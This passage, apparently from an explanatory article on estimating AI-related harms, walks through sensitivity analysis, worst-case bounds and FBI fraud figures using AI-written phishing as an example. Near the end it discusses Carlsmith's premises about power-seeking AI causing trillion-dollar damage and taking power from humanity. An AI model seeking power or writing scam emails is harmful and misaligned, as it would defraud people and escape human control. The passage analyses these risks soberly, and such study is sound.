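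The choice of baseline matters even more. A third group received emails written by human experts, and 54% of them clicked, the same share as for the AI emails. AI therefore raised the click rate by 42 percentage points for a scammer who would otherwise have sent ordinary spam, but it added nothing for one who would otherwise have written expert emails, so the formula gives an added loss of zero in that case.

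That zero could be wrong because the formula assumes that AI doesn't change the number of messages sent. AI also makes personal emails easier to write, so the same scammer might send ten times as many. His victims' losses would then rise tenfold even if each message was no more convincing. Better estimates of the three original inputs would not have corrected this error. The formula should have compared total losses with and without AI, allowing both the number of messages and the success rate to change.

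### Testing the answer

Sensitivity analysis means trying different values for each input, as in the scam example. Its weakness is that people tend to vary the inputs but not the formula. It is more useful when someone has a decision in mind, because they can then look for the value at which the decision would change.

Suppose a government could halve these scam losses by spending $20 million a year on better email filters. The filters are worth buying if the losses exceed $40 million a year. With the other inputs at their best estimates, losses reach that level when about 0.9% of clickers lose money. The guess was 1%, with a range from 0.1% to 10%, so the government can't tell whether the filters are worth buying and should find out more first. If the filters cost only $1 million a year, they would be worth buying if more than about 0.04% of clickers lost money. That is below the whole range,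 so the government could go ahead unless the estimates for several other inputs were also too high.

Ord and colleagues apply this method to the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose people would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would have to be below 0.15%. Nobody can calculate the real probability, but a supporter of the collider has to defend the claim that it is below this critical value.

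A worst-case bound is the worst the answer could possibly be. If even the bound is too low to change a decision, no better estimate is needed. Setting every input in the scam example to its high value gives about $11 billion, which is too large to be useful. The FBI's total is a much better bound, since AI can't have added more than the whole $215 million to reported phishing losses. If victims reported only a tenth of their losses, the bound would be $2.15 billion. Some losses that begin with a phishing email may also appear under another type of fraud, so a careful analyst would raise the bound further.

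The FBI, which now counts AI-related fraud separately, received 22,364 complaints about it in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams account for $632 million of this, and that the bureau says its figures could be too low. That leaves about $260 million for every other kind of AI-assisted fraud, which makes the top of the $2 million to $1 billion range look doubtful. But the FBI's figures cover all losses from AI-related fraud, not just the losses AI added, and many of these victims might have fallen for a scam that a person wrote. Complaints about phishing and spoofing fell from nearly 300,000 in 2023 to about 192,000 in 2025, while AI systems were improving quickly. The fall doesn't prove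 that AI had no effect, but it is evidence against any estimate that implies a surge.

AI developers publish threat reports about accounts they have caught misusing their models, and these could replace a guess about the number of messages with an observed rate. Suppose a developer found 200 accounts writing scams and each had produced 10,000 messages. The total would be at least 2 million messages. If the developer catches between one in twenty and half of such accounts, the true number is between 4 million and 40 million. The reports would still leave out scammers who run open-weight models on their own computers, and they wouldn't show how many messages reached an inbox. For a usable rate, the developer would also have to say how many accounts it had checked.

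Researchers can test old estimates against what happened later. If a person gives many 90% ranges, about nine in ten should contain the true value. If only six in ten do, her new ranges should be wider. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a model of catastrophes correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. For AI, that could mean checking a model of cyberattacks against last year's minor attacks.

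These checks work for inputs and totals, but not for a counterfactual estimate as a whole. Next year's records will show how much Americans lost to scams, and perhaps how many scam messages AI wrote, but not how much Americans would have lost without AI. Someone can therefore be accurate on every input she can check and still be wrong about how much AI changed the losses.

### Steps that nobody can measure

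Some inputs remain guesses because an experiment to measure them would cause the harm being studied. To measure what share of people who click on a phishing email lose money, researchers would have to steal from them. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a study that didn't measure clicks either, because testing such emails on the people they target raises serious ethical concerns. Participants instead judged how suspicious AI-written and real scam emails looked. Police records or banks' data on defrauded customers might improve the guess without an experiment, but they cover only victims who come forward.

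Other steps can't be measured because they haven't happened and may happen only once. No experiment can show whether AI systems that had done $1 trillion of damage would go on to take power from humanity. Carlsmith's last premise, that losing power to machines would be an existential catastrophe, depends largely on what people value rather than on prediction, and he gives this as one reason not to defer to the superforecasters' estimate of 40%. If they had accepted his 95%, the product of their estimates would have risen from 0.2% to 0.5%.

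An analyst can often stop the chain before such a step. Multiplying only the first four premises gives the probability that power-seeking AI does more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070. Carlsmith's figures imply about 14% and the superforecasters' about 10%, so the two estimates are close at this point, although they differ by a factor of 25 at the end of the chain. Both are still judgements, and being close doesn't make them right. But at 10%, a precaution that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth up to $10 billion even if the damage stopped at $1 trillion, and a government could decide to buy it without settling whether humanity would lose control.
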